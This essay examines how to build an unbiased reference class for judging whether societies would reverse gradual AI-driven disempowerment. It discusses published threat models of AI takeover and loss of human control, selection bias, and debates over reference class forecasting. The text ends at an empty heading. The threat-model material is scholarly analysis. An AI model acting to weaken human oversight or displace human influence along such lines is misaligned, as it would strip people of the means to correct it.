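# How to build an honest reference class for whether societies would correct AI-driven disempowerment

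## The argument from past corrections and the base rate it needs

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and judgment. Firms, governments and private people each hand a little more work and more decisions to machines because they benefit from doing so, and over years or decades people lose the ability to steer the institutions they live under. This can happen without the event that many accounts of AI catastrophe describe, in which a powerful system escapes control and quickly takes over.

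Some people argue that societies would probably notice and reverse AI-driven disempowerment because they have reversed slow harms before, often after noticing them late. This argument depends on what share of comparable slow harms societies have corrected, and how long they took.

A slow harm is one that builds up over years or decades with no single event that forces a response. A correction is a deliberate social response that stops or reverses the harm to a stated degree and lasts for a stated time. A harm that fades by itself does not count as corrected, and neither does one that continues despite a government ban. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to use in forecasting it. The base rate of correction is the share of those cases in which societies corrected the harm within a stated time.

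### Why AI might weaken the means of correction

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes that people want. The first is that people exert explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The second is that institutions depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. A company needs workers, as well as customers who earn wages. An ideology needs living adherents, which limits how much it can harm them before it dies out. This dependence restrains institutions even where nobody votes, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen institutions operate without it.

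If AI does most of the work, a state no longer depends on its citizens. It can live on taxes from AI profits and has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with rentier states, which live largely on oil revenue or other outside income and can act more independently of their citizens because they tax them less. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. Even the cruellest regimes of the past relied on people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this reliance left their subjects some influence and brought the regimes down when they failed to meet basic needs.

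Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would see this happening and stop it. They answer that the pressures spread from one part of society to another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Remedies can also backfire. If a state taxes AI profits and pays an income to displaced workers, the workers are better off, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them, so the economic problem has become a political one. A country that holds back from AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind countries that do not. They conclude that the process "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction", although they believe people can still intervene.

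This is an argument from mechanism, and most of its steps concern conditions that have not yet existed. Rentier states come closest to evidence, but they fit only in part. Oil revenue freed their governments from taxing citizens, yet people still staffed the ministries and the police.

### The case for expecting a response

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely, but leave out negative feedback, in which growing harm provokes growing resistance. People interpret what a technology is doing to them, and some organise against it. This countermobilisation can redirect the technology. Institutions also differ across the European Union, China and the United States, so AI should spread at different speeds in each, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global.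 Jedlička adds a psychological mechanism called reactance, in which people who feel that something threatens a freedom they value become motivated to restore it.

Some of this resistance has already begun. Jedlička cites the strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI, and notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals who may organise better than earlier groups did. Jedlička's older precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which rioters broke threshing machines.

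These precedents show that disruptive machines provoke revolt, but not that revolt works. Jedlička grants that the direct effects were often short-lived, and a few years of machine-breaking would not count as a correction under the definition above. The charge of omission is also somewhat too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider checks between institutions, and argue that these may fail or make matters worse. They treat open conflict only briefly, suggesting that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and suppress it. The disagreement is largely about timing. Strikes hurt employers who need workers, and protests worry governments that need cooperation, so opposition has most force before AI removes those needs. Jedlička's mechanisms favour correction if people mobilise while they still have that leverage.

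*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a different reason to expect time to respond. Kapoor and colleagues consider advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society transforms. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They describe existing institutions as an important source of stability but in need of serious reform, and they call resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from damage, the most neglected defence against AI risks. A slower transition gives a society more years to correct a harm, but Kapoor and colleagues do not promise that it will use them, since their hopes depend on reforms that still have to be carried out.

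Neither line of argument gives a frequency. Jedlička comes closest, writing that societies have often avoided technological traps through self-correcting mechanisms, but immediately warns of survivorship bias. Survivorship bias is the error of estimating the odds from surviving cases when the failed ones are no longer visible.

### The outside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story that Kahneman later used to illustrate it in an article with Dan Lovallo. Kahneman belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, which estimated that it would need another 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had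 taken from the same stage. The expert answered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert's answer had two parts, a share that never finished and a range of times for those that did. A forecast about slow harms needs the same two parts. It also matters that the expert had known these facts all along and had still joined in the optimistic estimate. Flyvbjerg, who studies the planning of large projects, turned the lesson into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

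1. Identify a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the projects to be truly comparable.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For British roads, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used a reference class of 172 completed projects. Planners who would accept a 50% chance of going over budget had to add 15% to their estimate, and those who would accept only a 20% chance had to add 32%. The more cautious planners would therefore budget £132 million for a road estimated at £100 million, without having to guess what would go wrong on it.

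The method has a good record in this field. The British government made it compulsory for large projects in 2003, and Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared 39 large transport projects approved after that date with an earlier Treasury review of 50 public projects. The average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5%. Of the 39 projects, 62% came in within budget, against a target of 50%. Among 68 American projects whose planners used computer simulation and no reference class, 53% came in within budget, against a target of 70%. The improvement reflects more accurate budgets, since Park measured costs against estimates that already included the added reserves. Individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park counted only completed projects, and so missed many of the worst, which their sponsors had cancelled.

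Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found the evidence favourable overall but mixed. The method helps most when the past cases closely resemble the new one. In Iceland, where road planners already forecast costs well, one study found no clear reason to adopt it. The review also describes a trade-off between the size of a reference class and the similarity of its members. A class of all road projects is large but very varied, and each condition added to make the projects more alike leaves fewer of them.

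Road planners can draw on hundreds of finished projects, listed in a register, with outcomes measured in money. A forecaster of slow harms has no agreed register and must decide what counts as one harm before counting any. This leaves more freedom in choosing a reference class, which encourages what forecasters call reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion.

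Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes that lie beyond all precedent, and that a suitable class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Kulveit and colleagues in effect claim that AI is such a case, because past societies corrected their harms while institutions still needed people. Whether this difference should decide which cases belong in the class is a separate dispute. A forecaster could instead keep a broad class and lower the estimate for AI afterwards. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) warns that adjusting for the special features of a case can bring back the bias that the method removes, so an adjustment needs strong evidence. The warning also applies to an optimist who raises the estimate because modern societies are better informed than earlier ones.

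### Choosing cases without regard to how they ended

A reference class has to include failures. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) requires a mixture of successful and unsuccessful projects, because otherwise planners don't have to consider the whole range of outcomes. For slow harms, the equivalent requirement is outcome-independent sampling, in which a harm is equally likely to be included whether or not it was corrected.

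The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) showed in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* how studying mainly successes can mislead. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth in developing countries usually studied the success stories: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments had kept tight control of workers and unions during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars inferred that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and offered reasons such as the need to attract foreign investment or to keep skilled labour cheap.

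Geddes tested the idea on a much wider set of developing countries. She excluded communist states, high-income oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war, but she did not select countries by their growth rate. She scored each country from 1 to 4 for labour repression, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones. Repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. Geddes noted that such a simple test could not disprove the theory, since a real effect might emerge once other causes were taken into account. But the test did show that the five success stories had never been evidence for the theory.

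A sample can favour one outcome even when nobody looks at outcomes when choosing cases. Geddes also plotted the East Asian countries alone, as a regional specialist might, and repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth among them. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in this period and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing countries by region was nearly the same as choosing them by growth. Drawing slow harms from a list of environmental treaties would have a similar effect, because a treaty exists only where governments have already agreed to act.

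A study's end date can mislead in the same way, and Geddes's example of this is a supposed correction. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that inflation would come under control in time, as competing groups saw that their contest was futile and politicians came to understand the problem. His evidence was Chile, where inflation had fallen from 84% in 1955 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961, the last year of the study. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned the lesson. The two low years looked like the work of one conservative government. This is why the definition of correction specifies how long an improvement must last.

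Geddes was mainly concerned with how selecting cases by their outcome distorts findings about causes, but it distorts base rates even more. A researcher who studies only fast-growing countries may still happen to find a true cause of growth, but one who collects only corrected harms will find a correction rate of 100%, whatever the true rate is.

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias is a real danger in case studies, but observe that disputes about it are often disagreements over how to define the outcome and which comparison is appropriate. Two researchers could sample the same harms fairly and still report different correction rates if one counts a harm as corrected when it has fallen by half and the other only when it has nearly gone. Random selection cannot settle that difference, so they have to agree on the definition before they look at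 the cases.

### How far a biased list can mislead

Most lists of past harms include some that were never corrected, but corrected harms are easier to find. A correction tends to leave behind a law, a date and people who take credit for it, while an uncorrected harm may not even have a name. Simple algebra shows how much this affects the base rate.

Let p be the true share of slow harms that societies corrected, and let s be the number of times likelier a corrected harm is to appear on the list than an uncorrected one. Suppose there are N harms in all and the list catches each uncorrected harm with probability q. It then catches each corrected harm with probability sq. The list will contain about Npsq corrected harms and N(1 − p)q uncorrected ones. Dividing the corrected harms by the total cancels N and q, which leaves

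listed correction rate = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If the true correction rate is 40% and corrected harms are five times likelier to be listed, the formula gives 2 / (2 + 0.6), or 77%. For example, if societies corrected 400 of 1,000 slow harms, a historian who finds half of the corrected harms and a tenth of the others will list 200 corrections and 60 failures. Corrections then make up a large majority of the list, although societies corrected only a minority of the harms. The list still looks balanced because nearly a quarter of its entries are failures.

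| True rate of correction | Listed rate, s = 1 | Listed rate, s = 2 | Listed rate, s = 5 | Listed rate, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 40% | 40% | 57% | 77% | 87% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 92% | 96% |

Because N and q cancel, a longer list does not reduce the bias. A historian who gathers ten times as many cases in the same way will still get 77%, and will be more confident in it. The bias can run in the other direction. A writer on the collapse of civilisations may be more likely to record the failures, and if corrected harms are only half as likely to be listed, a true rate of 40% appears as 25%.

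The formula can also be solved for the true rate, which is L / (L + s(1 − L)), where L is the listed rate. If nine in ten harms on a list ended in correction, the true rate is 90% if s is 1, 64% if s is 5 and 31% if s is 20. Without an estimate of s, such a list doesn't show whether most harms were corrected. The list can't supply that estimate because it omits the harms needed to calculate it. Estimating s requires a source that recorded harms before anyone knew how they would end.

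## A hand-picked list of averted disasters and the dispute over which class applies

The boldest form of the argument from past corrections is the "Law of Slow-Moving Disasters", proposed by Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*. It holds that people always find a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster once they can see it coming. Adams gave four examples. Thomas Malthus predicted that a growing population would run out of food, but farming technology improved. Many people expected a global nuclear war, which has not happened. Others expected the oil to run out, but companies kept finding new ways to extract it. Pessimists thought US debt would destroy the economy, but when Adams wrote, the deficit was shrinking and the stock market was rising.

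A law without exceptions implies a 100% base rate of correction. Adams's list cannot support that figure or any other, because Adams picked only disasters that people seemed to have avoided. Each example is still worth checking against the definitions of a slow harm and a correction.

### Checking the four examples

Famine is the best of the four examples. A food shortage can build up over decades, and plant breeders, governments and farmers worked deliberately to raise crop yields. But Malthus predicted only that population would outrun food if nothing held it back, and the possible checks he listed included later marriage and birth control as well as hunger, disease and war. Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, so better farming only partly explains why the predicted famine didn't happen, and most parents who had fewer children were not trying to prevent one.

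Although the danger of nuclear war has lasted for decades, it is not a slow harm, because most of the destruction would come within hours. It is also a censored case, meaning that observation ends before the outcome is known, because several countries still have the weapons. One reader on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, doubted that anyone had found a way to avoid this disaster. There were several near-launches, and then the Soviet Union fell apart peacefully, to general surprise. The example also suffers from survivorship bias, because few people would be compiling lists of averted disasters after an all-out nuclear war.

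Oil depletion is slow, and drillers did relieve the shortage for profit. Whether that counts as a deliberate social response depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. The profit motive matters for the comparison with AI because scarce oil becomes expensive, which rewards anyone who finds more. Human influence has no market price that rises as it becomes scarce, and in gradual disempowerment firms profit from making the problem worse.

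In the debt example, Adams cited a smaller deficit as evidence about the debt, which was still growing. A government's deficit is the amount it borrows in a year, and its debt is the total it owes. A government that owes $100 billion and borrows $10 billion one year and $5 billion the next has halved its deficit but now owes $115 billion.

| Example | Slow harm? | Corrected? | Deliberate response? |
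|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Yes | Largely | In part |
| Nuclear war | No | Unsettled | In part |
| Oil shortage | Yes | So far | By companies seeking profit |
| US debt | Yes | No | No |

Adams would score this list as four corrections out of four. If nuclear war is excluded and the debt is counted as uncorrected, the score is two out of three. It falls to one out of three if a market response does not count as a correction, and to zero if falling birth rates also disqualify famine. The correction rate therefore ranges from 100% to zero, depending on rules that Adams never stated.

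### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert made the narrower claim that forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a bad outcome, an error he called sleepwalk bias. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution. Many forecasts of environmental disaster, and of computer failures at the start of 2000, also underestimated how much people would do to prevent these problems.

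Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. The other is that forecasters mix up predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen if nobody acts, so a warning that worked looks, in hindsight, like a failed prediction.

Schubert rejected the comparison with Adams's law. Sleepwalk bias is one reason to think that forecasts are too gloomy, but other reasons might outweigh it. Testing Adams's law also requires knowing what share of slow harms societies corrected, whereas testing for sleepwalk bias requires comparing that share with the share forecasters expected. If forecasters expected societies to correct 20% of slow harms and societies corrected 40%, sleepwalk bias would be real even though most slow harms went uncorrected.

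A reader proposed testing the idea on a representative sample of predictions and warnings, but admitted that one would be hard to collect. Schubert's own examples are not representative, and Schubert accepted that the bias should vary with circumstances. People are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they notice it late or cannot act after noticing it. Unlike the year 2000 problem, gradual disempowerment has no known deadline and no known repair. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's ability to act also declines as the harm grows.

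### Slavery, smoking and the missing rules

Other LessWrong readers looked for counterexamples to Adams's law. One listed the Mongol invasions, Hitler, pre-industrial deforestation, tobacco, overfishing, the African slave trade and antibiotic resistance, whose outcome was still open. Another asked what it meant to say that people had failed to fix these "in time". The discussion then turned mostly to smoking and slavery, and stalled.

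The two readers largely agreed on the facts about smoking but disagreed about whether to count it as one case or several. One considered it an obvious failure, because researchers had established at least sixty years earlier that smoking kills and the worldwide death rate was still rising. The other replied that the United States had reduced its death toll within a few decades, and that smoking in poorer countries was a separate and newer crisis. Smoking is therefore one uncorrected case if it is a single global harm, but two cases, one of them corrected, if rich and poor countries are counted separately. Counting every country separately could add dozens of smoking cases to the class.

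The readers disagreed about when to start counting the response time for slavery. One started in the 1780s, when British Quakers and their allies organised against the slave trade, which gives a response time of about twenty years, since Britain banned the trade in 1807. The other started around 1515, because enslavers knew from the beginning what they were doing to people, which gives nearly 300 years. The answer also depends on whether the harm was the trade or slavery itself, since Britain didn't pass its act to abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833.

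They could not agree on whether it matters who responds. The Mongol invasions show why it might. The Mamluks organised a strong defence of Egypt after Baghdad fell, while the rulers of Song China watched for decades as Genghis Khan assembled an army. The Mongols never repaired the system of succession that later broke up their empire. One entry on a list of disasters could therefore become three cases with different outcomes.

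The reader who defended the counterexamples thought it unnecessary to settle all this, and was right for the purpose of refuting a universal law, which takes only one foreseen disaster that kept getting worse for a long time. To estimate a base rate, however, the researcher must apply the same rules to every case. The exchange lacked inclusion criteria, the written rules that decide which cases enter the class. These would have fixed whether to count countries or the world, when the period for a response starts, how long it lasts, and whose response to look for. Without them, each reader already knew how each harm had ended and could describe it in whatever way suited the argument.

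### Reference class tennis

Adams's readers argued about individual cases, but people debating AI more often argue about whole classes of cases, and have done so for at least two decades. In October 2005, the economist Robin Hanson discussed on a mailing list whether anyone could forecast the arrival of AI from past experience (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). He proposed collecting earlier predictions of events that the predictors had called unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took.

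Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005), in the same exchange, called this class obviously biased because Hanson had chosen it after the question arose, with a fair idea of what it would contain. Hanson could just as well have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no ready-made list of cases, so a researcher working from memory would tend to recall the successes or the failures, depending on the thesis. Kahneman's curriculum team did not have this problem, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison. Yudkowsky concluded that no outside view of AI's arrival existed.

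Hanson replied that people nearly always think their own important problems are unique, and that Kahneman and Lovallo had warned against this excuse. Even a crude outside view usually improves on a forecaster's intuition, much as simple linear formulas often predict better than experts although the world is not linear. Hanson granted that researchers may bias a result if they drop cases because of how those cases would change it. The two were close on this point, since both objected to choosing cases to get a desired answer.

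The argument resumed in 2010 after a LessWrong user called taw published *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. Taw classed belief in the singularity, a predicted runaway growth of machine intelligence, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Commenters responded with other classes. Several pointed out that the industrial revolution had brought a new world. One replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also had a success rate of zero.

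Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". Hanson had already grouped AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have answered by grouping AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and concluded that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. Whatever happened, people would say afterwards that AI had resembled whichever precedent matched the outcome. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

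Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people said "outside view" to end an argument. Hanson, replying below the post, called this unfair because he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. He said that warning people that a kind of argument tends to be weak doesn't forbid them from making it. He also denied that forecasts divide neatly into inside and outside views, since all forecasts use abstractions. In his account, outside views rely on surface features widely known to be useful, while inside views rely on longer chains of inference about hidden workings, so the parties should compare how reliable their abstractions have been in the past.

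This defence applies to slow harms too. Someone who rejects every reference class must rely on an account of mechanisms, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues give, which has many steps and no record of successful forecasts. A rough class of past harms might at least show whether people who reasoned this way tended to be too pessimistic or too optimistic, but only if nobody chose the cases for their outcomes.

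Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, thought that reference class tennis, the dispute over which class applies, stops once people can explain the pattern. Goodhart's law, for example, states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a minister rewards schools for test scores, schools can raise scores without teaching children more. Because people understand why this happens, they can also tell when it won't, without debating which past targets are most like the new one. A shoe factory has no reason to distort its sales figures to influence a central bank that watches national output, because its sales are too small a part of the total.

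A comparable explanation of slow harms would specify when societies correct them. Kulveit and colleagues propose one condition, that institutions still need people, but this has hardly varied in the past, so it is hard to test against the historical record. Armstrong made an exception for outside views about human bias, which can hold across very different subjects because they require only that people keep making the same mistake. Sleepwalk bias is such a claim, so if there were evidence for it, it might apply to AI more readily than Adams's law.

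By 2021 the term “outside view” was itself causing confusion. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) listed the things people had begun to call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, although the research that gave the term its prestige had tested reference classes. The post advised people to stop using the term and name their method instead. A later reviewer of the post found the distinction between inside and outside views useful and thought it was enough to ask people what they meant.

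Kokotajlo also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer and less similar cases. By that standard, Adams offered four analogies rather than a reference class.

### Testing similarity

In his 2010 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a forecaster can safely rely on past cases only if the new case resembles them at least as closely as they resemble one another, and similar forces are at work in all of them. Suppose a student planned to finish three assignments 9 or 10 days early but finished each of them a day or two before the deadline. If the student now promises to finish the next one 8 days early, a forecaster should expect it about a day before the deadline, even if the student says this time is different. Yudkowsky compared this forecast to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

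Slow harms fit this test badly because they vary so much that the first condition can be easy to meet. AI-driven disempowerment may differ from smoking no more than the slave trade differs from the US debt. The result depends on which features the forecaster compares.

Smoking, overfishing, the slave trade and the US debt provide a simple illustration. Each gets a score of 1 or 0 for whether an industry profits from the harm, and another for whether the harm was obvious from the start. Smoking and overfishing score (1, 0), the slave trade (1, 1) and the debt (0, 0). The distance between two harms is the number of features on which they differ. The six pairs of past harms are 1.0 apart on average. Gradual disempowerment, scored (1, 0), is on average only 0.5 from the past harms, so it passes comfortably.

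We can add a third feature, whether the harm removes institutions' need for human work. All four past harms score 0, so the average distance between them stays at 1.0. Gradual disempowerment scores 1, which raises its average distance from them to 1.5, so it fails the test.

The second condition makes the choice of features important, because similarity helps with forecasting only if the shared features affect the outcome. If societies correct harms mainly because voters, workers and officials can withhold cooperation, the third feature is decisive and past harms belong to a different reference class. If the main reason is that evidence accumulates and public opinion shifts, the first two features may be the better guide. Applying Yudkowsky's test requires forecasters to state this disagreement openly, but it does not settle it.

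### The reference class problem in philosophy

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in a 1949 passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes. To find the probability of a single event, we must first place it in a class, but the same event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities.

*Multitudinous outside views* (2020), written by a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), illustrates the problem of choosing a reference class with the life expectancy of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. North Korean men live to 68 on average. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The class of dictators seems more relevant. The class of dictators who lead small nuclear powers and know that Muammar Gaddafi was killed after giving up Libya's nuclear programme seems more relevant still,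 but Kim is its only member.

Reichenbach advised using the most specific class for which good statistics exist. This doesn't settle which class to use when a case belongs to two such classes and nobody has statistics for their overlap. Suppose researchers knew the correction rate for harms from which an industry profits, and the rate for harms that spread across borders, but had too few cases with both features. Reichenbach thought no inference was possible in this situation. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues instead that the two known rates often support a reasonable conclusion about the overlap.

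Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency in a class. Other versions avoid it, but only by leaving it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. A forecaster who reports a 70% belief that societies will correct AI disempowerment, without choosing a class, still has to explain why that number deserves attention.

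One reference class can still be better than another. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, accepts that every probability depends on a choice about which features of a situation to use. A doctor who tells a patient with a certain gene mutation that her risk of breast cancer is 87% has chosen to describe her by that mutation, and another doctor might use different features. But Höltgen points out that people can check such choices against results. Predictions are calibrated when their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, if 100 events each had a predicted probability of 60%, about 60 of them should happen.

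Researchers could check a class of slow harms in this way. They could calculate the correction rate from half of the cases, chosen at random, and use it to predict the number of corrections in the other half. This requires enough cases, and Höltgen gives a formula for how many. If a method makes d predictions drawn at random from a larger set, the share of possible samples in which its average error looks better than its true average error by at least ε is no more than

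exp(−dε²/2)

Suppose a method overstates the probability of correction by 20 percentage points on average. To appear off by 5 points or less, it must be tested on a sample that understates its error by at least 15 points, so ε is 0.15. With 500 cases, at most 0.4% of samples would be this misleading, and with 200 cases about 11%. With four cases, the length of Adams's list, the limit is 96%, which rules out almost nothing. The formula also assumes an unbiased sample, which Adams's list is not.

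Passing the check would not make a class informative about AI. A single rate for all slow harms can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the harms that societies correct from those they don't. Höltgen's argument also applies only to new cases that could have come from the same population, so it leaves Yudkowsky's question about the barrel unanswered.

### How far the choice of class moves an estimate

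Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, compared many reference classes for the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in all areas. The classes included the arrival of a more intelligent species, earlier inventions, known threats to human survival and defective products. The starting probability that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one chose and how one combined them.

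The estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. This outcome is closer to gradual disempowerment, and its range is much narrower, though still twelvefold. Neither set of figures is a base rate of correction, because Freitas-Groff was estimating how much control people might lose, not how often they regain it.

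In one calculation, the same extinctions give very different estimates of the risk AGI poses to other species, depending on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out within tens of thousands of years of humans arriving. If AGI belongs in a class with humans alone, the estimated risk to other species is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that their arrival had caused. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%.

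People can hand-pick slow harms in the same way. A pessimist can include only the few that most resemble AI disempowerment, and an optimist can add many minor problems that governments solved without much trouble.

Freitas-Groff thought the tennis objection was informative but did not invalidate the comparison. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and readers can see which classes someone must favour to reach a high or low estimate. Here, the more weight people give to humans' effect on animals, the more worried they should be. This is a fair defence of the comparison as a starting point, which is all Freitas-Groff claimed for it, but a weaker defence of the averages, because the weights were partly intuitive.

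*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (2026) groups AI with past technological revolutions and argues that most of these harmed the people who lived through them. The harm lasted roughly 10,000 years after the invention of agriculture and about 100 years after the start of the industrial revolution. The author grants that the sample is tiny and that AI might instead belong in a class with the emergence of a new, smarter species.

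The essay also discloses how the author built the sample. Agriculture and industry had inspired the thesis, so the author asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations and then for their short-term effects. ChatGPT listed benefits, but when the author asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been harmful at first, it supplied one for all five. The description of the outcomes therefore depended on the question. A count of corrections would depend just as much on the time limit. If the industrial revolution's harms lasted a century, they count as corrected under a 150-year limit but not under a 50-year one.

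### What could end the game

One remedy is to write the criteria before looking at outcomes, which answers Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint that people choose a class with the result already in mind. But everyone who studies slow harms already knows how smoking and the slave trade turned out, and can write general-looking rules with those cases in mind. Yudkowsky also suspected that a long list of criteria would make matters worse, because each item gives motivated people another chance to bend the result. That is a real danger, but unwritten criteria are just as easy to bend and much harder for others to inspect. Written rules protect best when researchers apply them to a list that someone compiled for another purpose, and when the people who decide which harms qualify do not see how those harms ended.

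Forecasters can also report several classes. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends this, arguing that every class reflects some model of the world and that good forecasters consult more than one. But the combined rate can depend heavily on how the classes are averaged. Freitas-Groff's three figures for megafauna have an arithmetic mean of 19% and a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of about 3%. Commenters on the post added that the number of possible classes is practically unlimited and that near-duplicates can make one opinion look like several. One offered $100 for a way to weight the classes. Reporting separate rates, with the rules for each, is therefore more honest than reporting a single average.

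In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), an earlier LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested using only the cases that belong to both sides' classes. This removes cases that either side considers irrelevant, but it may leave very few. The discussion also included a proposal to collect data and test which rules of thumb the data support. This would take more work, but it could show that one side's class predicts better.

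The most promising remedy is for opponents to agree on the rules before anyone counts. Someone who expects societies to correct AI disempowerment will want to count smoking country by country, while someone who doubts it will want to count it once. If neither knows the total yet, they have reason to choose a rule both could defend, or to agree to report the result both ways. It would also help for both sides to examine how well their abstractions have worked in the past, as Hanson suggested. They could also follow Yudkowsky's suggestion to list the underlying events without labels and ask how much they can learn from those events about the new case.

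Even when opponents agree, they can share a blind spot. Both sides of the LessWrong argument drew on famous harms, and a harm usually becomes famous because someone raised the alarm about it.

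## Environmental and health hazards chosen because someone warned of them

A warning is a convenient place to begin a case because it has a date, so researchers can measure how long a society took to respond, and because it shows that somebody already knew enough to object. The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case studies of hazards, organised around such warnings.

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) contains 14 case studies, including ones on overfishing, radiation, asbestos, mad cow disease and the gases that damage the ozone layer. A second volume in 2013 added cases including leaded petrol, second-hand tobacco smoke, the insecticide DDT, and newer technologies whose dangers were still in dispute, such as mobile phones.

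### How the agency chose its cases

According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the first volume, the editors picked "well-known hazards" whose effects scientists now understood well enough to judge how governments and civil society had dealt with them. They asked the author of each case study four questions:

1. When did the first credible scientific warning appear?
2. What did regulators and others do to reduce the risk, or fail to do, and when?
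3. What costs and benefits followed, and who bore them?
4. What lessons might help people make better decisions in future?

The editors wanted authors to judge past decisions by "the spirit of the times" and not with hindsight. This was difficult because many of the authors had taken part in the events. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The editors disclosed this and expected the authors to be as objective as they could. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editor chose topics for the second volume with help from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health. Authors then worked from seven questions.

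Every case in the first volume, and most across both volumes, is what the agency calls a false negative, meaning a real hazard that governments failed to act on despite warnings. The first volume's editors also wanted some false positives, in which governments acted on a warning that proved unfounded, and they invited industry representatives to suggest examples. One suggestion was a book containing about 25 examples. On closer examination, the people who had recommended the book would not put forward even the strongest half-dozen.

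### Asbestos, 1898 to 1999

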